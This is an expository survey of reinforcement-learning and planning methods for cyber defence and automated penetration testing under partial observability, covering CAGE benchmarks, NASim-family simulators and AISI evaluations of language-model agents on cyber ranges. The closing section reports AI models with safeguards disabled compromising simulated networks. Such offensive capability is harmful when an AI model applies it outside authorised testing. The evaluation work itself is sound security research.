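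A defender also needs to remember its own actions. In CAGE 4, the simulator silently discards any order to an agent that is still carrying out its previous one. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the documented observation does not show whether an agent is busy, so an agent that relies on it has to work this out from its last action and how long that action takes. H-MARL Expert and KEEP, the other leading defender with public code, instead read the simulator's busy flag. Ignoring the flag lowered KEEP's score by 99.6 points per episode and H-MARL Expert's by 146.0, almost entirely because the simulator deducts one point for every Restore order, including those it discards.

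### Searching from a belief

Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, modelled CAGE 2 as a POMDP based on the simulator's source code. Each host has one of five intrusion states: unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised, or under the attacker's full control. The state also records which services are running and which decoys are active.

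C-POMCP extends POMCP with a graph of which variables affect which others, and uses the graph to rule out combinations of defensive actions that cannot be optimal. This leaves the search with fewer branches, and it provably converges to an optimal strategy as the search time grows.

### Grouping beliefs and improving the policy online

The 2025 method of Hammar, Li and colleagues does part of the planning in advance:

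1. **Estimate the belief.** A particle filter turns alerts and past actions into a probability for each hidden state.
2. **Group the states.** An engineer or a neural network maps the hidden states to a smaller set of feature states. For example, a feature state might record only whether each network zone contains a compromised replica.
3. **Group the beliefs.** The planner keeps only beliefs over feature states whose probabilities are multiples of $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ sets the resolution.
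4. **Solve the small problem.** The planner spreads each representative belief back over the full states, works out the effect of an action and the resulting alerts, and rounds the updated belief to the nearest representative one. This gives an MDP with finitely many states. Dynamic programming solves it and produces a base policy and an estimated cost for every belief.
5. **Look ahead during operation.** Before each decision, the defender optimises over the next $\ell$ steps, simulates the base policy for $m$ further steps and adds the estimated cost of what remains. It takes the best first action, then repeats the process at the next step. This is called rollout.

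The estimated cost $\tilde J$ and the optimal cost $J^*$ satisfy

$$|\tilde J(b) - J^*(b)| \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in optimal cost between two beliefs that round to the same representative. Good groupings therefore combine beliefs with similar optimal costs. If the simulations evaluate the base policy exactly, rollout never makes it worse, and the remaining loss is at most $2\alpha^\ell/(1-\alpha)$ times the gap between the base policy's cost and the optimum. With $\alpha = 0.95$ and two steps of lookahead, that factor is 36, so the guarantee is loose.

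The first test used real attacks on eight virtual replicas with known vulnerabilities, spread over two of the testbed's three physical servers. Each step lasted 30 seconds. The eight replicas have $2^8 = 256$ joint states, which the planner left ungrouped. With $\rho = 2$, a representative belief is either certainty in one state or an even split between two, which makes $256 + 32{,}640 = 32{,}896$ beliefs. In the changed system, new background processes started at step 200 and altered the pattern of alerts. The costs are means over five evaluations, with standard deviations where they matter:

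| Policy | Planning or training | Time per decision | Cost, stable system | Cost, changed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recover every fifth step | none | 0.01 s | 168.1 | 168.1 |
| base policy | 17 min | 0.01 s | 106.0 | 114.5 |
| PPO | 80 min | 0.01 s | 19.7 ± 9.3 | 49.7 ± 13.7 |
| rollout ($\ell = 2$, $m = 20$) | 17 min | 19.3 s | 20.1 ± 0.5 | 20.9 ± 0.5 |

Rollout made up for a poor base policy. PPO did as well on average while the system was stable, but its results varied much more. After the system changed, rollout adapted in 19 seconds, not counting the time to update the model, while PPO needed more than 30 minutes of retraining. The original alert model came from 24,386 steps of measurement, which took more than eight days, so noticing and measuring a change might take far longer than adapting to it.

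The second test was CAGE 2, which has more than $10^{47}$ states. Hammar and colleagues reduced these to 427,500 feature states, defined by the attacker's position, its target and the active decoys. With $\rho = 1$, each representative belief assigns all probability to one feature state, so the base policy acts as if the most probable feature state were certain. In the tiger problem, an agent that did this would open a door after a single report. Lookahead can correct for this because it starts from the filter's actual belief.

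The tests used the B-line attacker, 100 steps per episode and 1,000 evaluations. In the harder version, decoys stop working at step 20, as they would if the attacker had learned to recognise them.

| Defender | Time per decision | Cost, standard | Cost, decoys fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, latest observation | 0.01 s | 280 | 341 |
| PPO, filtered belief | 0.01 s | 119 | 326 |
| Cardiff, latest observation | 0.01 s | 13.7 | 57.5 |
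| POMCP | 30 s | 29.5 | 53.2 |
| C-POMCP | 30 s | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| base policy | 0.01 s | 15.2 | 61.7 |
| rollout ($\ell = 2$, $m = 20$) | 14.8 s | 13.2 | 37.9 |

Cardiff is a specialised PPO agent from Cardiff University that trains for five hours. On the standard task, rollout and C-POMCP only match it. They outperform it when the decoys fail, but even then their penalties nearly triple, because knowing that the decoys are useless does not replace them. Rollout performs about as well as C-POMCP in half the time and is not specific to CAGE 2.

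The table is a poor test of memory. Giving PPO the filtered belief more than halved its cost on the standard task, but the same belief made no clear difference to Cardiff (13.3 against 13.7). The plain PPO baseline is also very weak. In a 2026 study of the same task, plain PPO scored −21.5, a cost of 21.5, compared with 280 in the table.

### Advice from a language model

*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to advise a PPO defender during training only. The program collects moments when a new host has just been compromised and, every ten rounds of training, sends up to 20 of them to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model recommends an action for each host, such as analysing or restoring it. When the defender's own choice matches the advice, training adds a bonus of at most 0.01 to the reward. The deployed defender never calls the language model, which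 avoids delays and the risk of trusting its output during an attack.

These are mean rewards in CAGE 2:

| Attacker | Training steps | PPO | PPO with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 100,000 | −89.7 | −61.3 |
| B-line | 300,000 | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| Meander | 100,000 | −139.9 | −98.8 |
| Meander | 300,000 | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice mostly speeds up learning, and by the end the gain against Meander is small. The list of compromised hosts comes from a breakdown of the reward, which depends on what the attacker has actually done, so the method probably also benefits from privileged information. The final score against B-line is still worse than Cardiff's.

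### Inferring the attacker's actions

The defender can also try to work out what the attacker is doing. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) train one network to compress two successive observations and the defender's action into a short code. A second network predicts the later observation from the earlier one, the defender's action and the code, which pushes the first network to encode what the attacker did. A third network learns to reproduce the code, and a fourth translates it into a named action and target, using labels that only the simulator can supply.

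The networks trained on 10,000 steps for each attacker in CAGE 2. These are the shares of correct predictions:

| Attacker | Correct to the host | Correct to the subnet |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Meander | 77.7% | 97.5% |
| Meander, then B-line after a random time | 83.8% | 95.9% |

Meander picks its targets more randomly, which makes them harder to predict. The switching attacker combines two strategies that the networks were already trained on, so it doesn't test them on an unfamiliar one. Samaddar and colleagues leave training defenders on these predictions to future work, so we don't yet know whether the predictions improve defence.

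### Changed and larger networks

A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so adding a host usually means retraining it. Reordering the hosts can also ruin its performance, because it has learned what each position in the input means. A graph neural network avoids these problems by treating hosts as nodes and connections as edges. It applies the same function to every node and combines each node's result with those of its neighbours, so the order of the nodes makes no difference.

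Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, tested this on CAGE 2 by shuffling the hosts after training:

| Defender | Attacker | Usual order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | B-line | −13.2 | −699.1 |
| Cardiff | Meander | −16.3 | −520.5 |
| graph-based | B-line | −41.8 | −41.8 |
| graph-based | Meander | −20.5 | −20.5 |

The graph-based defender keeps its score by design, but it does worse than Cardiff on the original network, and its loss against B-line is three times Cardiff's.

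Changes in network size are harder for agents to handle. Ramamurthy and Dhir also ran seven graph-based defenders from a 2024 study by Nyberg and Johnson, one for each network size from 10 to 16 hosts. On average, these defenders score −27 at their own size and −71 at the other six. Ramamurthy and Dhir's own agent averages −16.7 over all seven sizes, but they had fine-tuned it on those same networks, so that average is a training score.

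Training on more networks did not solve the problem either. The best version scored −34 when trained on 4 networks and −178 when trained on 1,024. Each run had about 20,000 episodes, or roughly 20 per network in the larger set, so the decline may reflect too little training rather than a limit of the architecture.

They also tested the agent on a network of 1,000 hosts, where it scored −2.4 against Meander and −50.8 against B-line. The near-perfect score against Meander does not show that the agent defends well, since Ramamurthy and Dhir note that designing an effective attacker for so large a network is difficult.

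In another test, the network changed halfway through an episode. Cardiff's reward per step fell from −0.47 at step 50 to −2.78 at step 75, close to the minimum of −3, while the graph-based agent's fell from −0.71 to −1.31. The graph-based agent had seen the new network in training, so the test measures how well it handles a sudden switch between familiar networks.

Other designs also make a defender independent of network size. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) compresses the network graph into a fixed-size vector, and copies of one trained agent defended CAGE 4 segments of different sizes. Entity-based policies also achieve this, by passing the hosts to a transformer as a list. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) notes that studies in this field often vary host counts or connections, but only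 some report the drop in performance from training to test, and only some change one factor at a time. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) provides a generator that extends CAGE 2 to 61 hosts. Its experiments increase the training budget along with the network size, so they show how well training scales rather than how well a trained policy transfers.

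### Unfamiliar attackers

A policy can generalise across attackers because it does not depend on their behaviour. In *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023), a learned defender coped with attackers it had not trained against, but so did a simple tripwire rule of this kind. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) cites considerable losses in CAGE 2 when earlier defenders met unseen attack strategies. Ramamurthy and Dhir trained one agent only against Meander and another only against B-line, then swapped the attackers. The agents scored −15.9 and −20.8, which looks good, but the size of any drop is unclear without their scores against the attackers they trained on.

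Singh and colleagues found that their policy for recovering hosts works against different attackers without retraining, since a malicious file needs the same response whoever put it there. The investigating policy depends on the attacker's habits, but brief fine-tuning made it about as good as a policy trained from scratch.

Rice and colleagues built a stronger attacker that gains control of hosts faster, returns to hosts it already controls and concentrates on disrupting services. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a stronger attacker does more damage to any defender. To estimate the avoidable part, Rice and colleagues added a simple rule that uses the true state to restore compromised hosts. It recovered about 67% of the additional loss for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert. A defender that could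 see where the attacker was could therefore have prevented much of the damage.

Small differences between CAGE 4 scores mean little. Two identical copies of KEEP can differ by up to 14.9 points over 100 episodes because the policy chooses its actions at random. The first and second entries on the public leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. Training KEEP again from scratch with three seeds gave scores between −317 and −190.

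### Attackers who adapt

All these attackers follow fixed rules, even the one that switches strategy, so their behaviour can be part of the transition probabilities $T$ and the defender's problem is a POMDP. If the attacker's type is unknown but stays the same, it is one more hidden fact, and a defender with memory can infer it during an episode. But if the attacker changes its behaviour in response to the defender's policy, $T$ depends on that policy. A belief computed with the old $T$ is then wrong, and a policy that was optimal against the old attacker may be easy to exploit.

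Suppose a defender can inspect one of two servers at each step, and the attacker chooses server A 60% of the time. The best policy against this attacker is to inspect A every time, which catches 60% of attacks. But an attacker who notices will always choose B, and the defender will catch nothing. Inspecting each server with probability one half catches half of all attacks on average, whatever the attacker does. In an ordinary POMDP, a policy that uses the full history never needs to randomise, but an opponent who adapts can exploit a predictable policy.

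The rollout method can respond to a new attacker strategy once someone has added it to the model, but it does not anticipate how the attacker will react to the defender. Hammar and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that removing it would require a game-theoretic model. Singh and colleagues also leave adaptive attackers to future work. Retraining against each new attacker restores performance only until the attacker changes again. Real intruders adapt, and this may be one reason learned defenders have stayed in simulators and testbeds. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy was learned by reinforcement learning.

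## Agents that test network security

In a penetration test, specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before an intruder does. They don't know what software each machine runs, they discover the layout piece by piece, and each scan reveals only one narrow fact. Researchers who automate this work train agents in simulators, where an action is an abstract move such as "scan host 3" and the program looks up whether it succeeds.

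### From planning to learning

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, modelled a network security test as a POMDP. The commercial tool they wanted to improve scanned every machine first and then planned as if the most likely configuration were certain. The scans took time, added network traffic and still left some doubt about the configuration.

In their model, the tester knows how the network is connected but not how each machine is configured. Its starting belief is based on what each machine ran at the previous test and how likely those programs are to have changed since. The configuration determines the outcome of every action, so the tester is uncertain only about the configuration, and every result, including a failure, reduces that uncertainty.

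In one example, gaining control of a machine gives a reward of 100 and each action subtracts 10. The agent has two ways to gain control, and neither works if a certain protection is switched on. After one encouraging scan, the second way has about a 20% chance of success and an expected value of $100 \times 0.2 - 10 = 10$. If the agent has already tried the first way and failed, the protection is probably on, so the chance drops to about 5%, the expected value becomes −5, and the best policy is to give up. An earlier planner gave each attempt its own fixed success probability, so it could not lower the second attempt's chance after the first failed.

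This one machine has 20 states, so six such machines would together have about $20^6$, or 64 million. Sarraute and colleagues therefore solved a separate POMDP for each machine and combined the solutions according to the network's structure. Where they could also solve the full problem, this approximation lost 2% of the attack's value on average and 14% at worst. The average loss rose to 4.4% at six machines, the largest size in the comparison. The approximation handled networks of about 100 machines in under 37 seconds, but they had no exact solution to compare it with at that size.

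*Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes poor scaling as the one critical issue with the POMDP approach. A reinforcement learning agent needs only a simulator to train in. Schwartz and Kurniawati released NASim (the Network Attack Simulator) in 2019, and it became the most widely used simulator for this purpose. Most later research made the problem easier by letting the agent see the full state.

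Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni (2020), in *POMDP + Information-Decay*, kept the belief and added a defender. At each step, any fact about the network that the tester is not currently acting on changes with probability $d$. Suppose the tester has just confirmed a fact that can take two values. The probability that it still holds $n$ steps later is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + (1-2d)^n\big)$$

With $d = 0.05$, this is 67% after ten steps and 52% after thirty, so the agent has to recheck old findings. A second version of the agent isn't given $d$ and infers it during the test as part of the hidden state. In simulations of two scenarios, both versions did better than earlier POMDP-based testers.

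In *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) criticised the usual way of measuring success, which was to train and test an agent on the same fixed network and count the training steps it needed to find the best route. NASimEmu varies the network, shuffles the hosts' identifiers so that the agent cannot memorise addresses, and includes in each observation everything the agent has found so far. A policy with a fixed-size input did well in its training scenarios but poorly in networks with a different layout and size. A policy that accepts input of any size did well in both, though Janisch and colleagues call this evidence initial.

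### Five kinds of memory in StochNASim

NASimEmu gives the agent a record of its findings. Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) asked whether an agent could do as well with a memory it learns for itself, in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*. The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

The simulator StochNASim generates a new network of five to eight hosts for each episode. Every host has one of two operating systems and runs some of the two available services and two available background processes. The agent has to gain full control of two hosts marked as sensitive. On each host it can run four kinds of scan and make eight kinds of attempt to gain control, each of which fits one combination of operating system and service or process. With eight hosts, that makes $8 \times 12 = 96$ actions. Each scan lowers the reward by 1 and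 each attempt lowers it by 3, while gaining full control of a sensitive host adds 100. An attempt that fits the host works 90% of the time.

An observation shows only the result of the last action. If the agent learns one host's operating system and then scans another host, the first result is no longer visible.

Simon and colleagues compared five versions of PPO. They tuned each version with 250 trials of up to 5 million steps, then ran the best settings on five new seeds.

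| Agent | What the policy can use | Steps to converge | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | the latest observation | 4 million | spread its actions fairly evenly over all types |
| Frame stack | the last 8 observations | 4 million | scan a little, and mostly try options in turn |
| Running maximum | the latest observation and the maximum of earlier ones | 1 million | scan, then choose the attempt that fits |
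| LSTM | a hidden vector | 4 million | scan, but take almost twice as many steps |
| Transformer-XL | up to 512 past steps | 2 million | never scan, and try every option in turn |

The agent with the running maximum also earned the highest return. Its policy takes both the maximum and the latest observation as input, because many actions leave the maximum unchanged and the agent would otherwise not detect that anything had happened.

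### Similar step counts, different policies

The agents with the running maximum, the frame stack and Transformer-XL all finished in 15 to 20 steps on average, although one scanned carefully and another never scanned. This can happen because the simulator is small.

According to the study, each host runs fewer services than exist. With only two services, each host runs one, so exactly one of the four possible attacks, one for each combination of operating system and service, works on it. An agent that tries the attacks in turn needs 2.5 attempts on average, at a total action cost of 7.5, ignoring the small chance that the right attack fails. An agent that first scans for the operating system and the service needs three steps, at a cost of 5. Blind trying therefore takes slightly fewer steps, and its disadvantage shows only in the return. With ten services and one on each host, there would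 be 20 combinations, and blind trying would take 10.5 attempts on average at a cost of 31.5, while scanning first would still cost 5.

The form of the memory may also have influenced what the agents learned. An agent that tries options in turn has to remember how far it has got. A stack or a transformer can hold signs of recent failures, but Simon and colleagues left the success and failure signals out of the maximum. A scan result stays in the maximum for the rest of the episode, while a failed attempt disappears after one step, so the agent that used the maximum had more reason to scan.

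### Memorised sequences

Simon and colleagues also trained the agent with the running maximum on four fixed networks, one of each size, for a million steps with five seeds. It scored 195 on those four networks and failed on 100 new ones. The same agent, trained on a newly generated network in every episode, scored 167 on both its training networks and new ones.

In a fixed network, scanning the same host always gives the same result. The agent can therefore learn a table that maps each sequence of observations to the next action, without learning what the observations mean. One or two findings are enough to identify which of the four networks it is in, after which it needs no more scans. This probably accounts for much of its 28-point lead. In a new network, the agent either encounters sequences that are not in the table, or sees a familiar opening and follows the table to a route that doesn't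 exist.

Bertran and colleagues found the same pattern in CoinRun. In terms of the epistemic POMDP, the agent had almost nothing to be unsure about while training on the four networks. The comparison covers only the running maximum, so it doesn't show whether an LSTM or a transformer would memorise more or less.

### Does the running maximum win in general?

Simon and colleagues conclude that the task does not need a computationally demanding memory architecture. Their results on StochNASim support this, but that simulator is unusually well suited to a memory that takes the maximum over past observations.

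A host's operating system, services and processes never change during an episode. The only things that can change are its reachability, whether the agent has discovered or compromised it, and the agent's level of access, and with no defender present nothing reverses these changes. Everything recorded in the maximum therefore stays true, and the record approaches the real state as the agent explores. If facts changed at the rate of $d = 0.05$, a finding from ten steps earlier would be wrong a third of the time but would still be recorded as certain. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made records could become brittle in networks where hosts shut down or firewall rules change.

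False readings would also be a problem for an agent that remembers by taking a maximum over past observations, because the maximum never drops them. In *Modelling and Intelligent Decision of Partially Observable Penetration Testing* (2024), the simulator alters part of an observation with a fixed probability, and the agent uses a recurrent Q-network rather than a maximum.

A zero in the observations can mean either that a host lacks a property or that the agent has not scanned for it. This causes no problem with StochNASim's settings, because each host runs exactly one of two services. A service scan therefore always turns one of the two entries into a 1, and two zeros can only mean that no scan has taken place. The same holds for processes and operating systems. If some hosts ran no listed service, the agent could not tell a scanned host without services from an unscanned one. An extra entry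 per host and scan type, set to 1 once the agent has run that scan, would remove the ambiguity.

The new networks in the generalisation test came from the same generator as the training networks, and the agents had learned its regularities. Every agent except the LSTM earned its highest average return on networks of seven hosts. Simon and colleagues explain that the generator puts at most five hosts in a user subnet, so the seventh host always fills the last place in one. An eighth host opens a new subnet, and all the agents except plain PPO did worse on networks of that size. A strategy that relies on where the seventh host is placed would not help in a network built by different rules.

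The ranking of the learned memories is less certain than the result for the maximum. For the LSTM, the search chose the highest learning rate and the largest batch size available, so better settings may lie outside its range. The search also had no separate learning rate for the recurrent part, which Luo and colleagues found necessary for stable training in off-policy agents. All five agents used PPO, so the study does not show how the maximum would compare under another learning algorithm.

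### Larger networks

*NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026), the same group's next simulator, runs on graphics processors, which made simulation up to 80 times faster. The group trained agents on networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts. The agents' policies read an accumulated record of past observations, and one version added an LSTM on top of it. The LSTM raised the share of networks solved at almost every setting, so the record alone was not the best memory at these sizes. The LSTM may have helped partly by making the policy network larger.

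The learning algorithm also mattered. After a billion steps on 40-host networks, PPO solved about 15% of test networks and PQN, a form of Q-learning that runs many simulations in parallel, solved about 37%. Neither policy is useful yet, as the paper says.

The choice of training networks had a larger effect than the LSTM. The tests varied how densely the subnets were connected, including densities that no agent had trained on. On 26 hosts, agents that trained on random, densely connected networks solved on average 29% of the test networks without the LSTM and 19% with it. Three methods that revisit networks where the agent still performs far below what is possible all stayed above 90% with the LSTM. Training on sparse networks worked best for 26 and 40 hosts, even when the test networks were denser. In a sparse network the agent can reach fewer hosts, so the tasks are shorter and it can solve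 some of them early in training. Generating a new network for every episode prevents memorisation, but the agent learns little if it fails in nearly all of them.

These solve rates may overstate how well the agents cope with hidden information. To save training time, the program blocks attempts that don't fit a host's configuration. As the paper describes it, this block depends on the true configuration, so the agent can learn from the list of permitted actions much of what it would otherwise have to scan for.

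### Language-model agents in official evaluations

For a language-model agent, the record of findings is the transcript. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests such agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build for the purpose. The range called The Last Ones has about 20 hosts in four subnets, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. These are the outcomes from 2026:

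| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for the first two ranges date from the spring, when AISI first saw a model complete Cooling Tower. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the publicly available versions. The count of 12 runs comes from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*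 (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

Memory limited earlier models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* lists trouble keeping track of state among the reasons many of them stopped improving when given more tokens, along with poor recovery from failures and weak long-range planning. Models released from November 2025 on made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI gave the models a compaction tool for these long runs. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

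AISI could not precisely separate the gain from the tools around the model from the gain from the model itself, so the size of compaction's contribution is unknown. Comparing older and newer models is more informative, because both had the same type of tools and the newer ones gained more from the extra tokens. This suggests that newer models use a long history better, though better planning would produce the same result.

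As in StochNASim, notes that the agent made early in a run were unlikely to go out of date, because the spring ranges had no active defenders and no security team responded in Zero Energy. An agent in a defended network would have to notice when its notes were out of date, and these evaluations did not test that.
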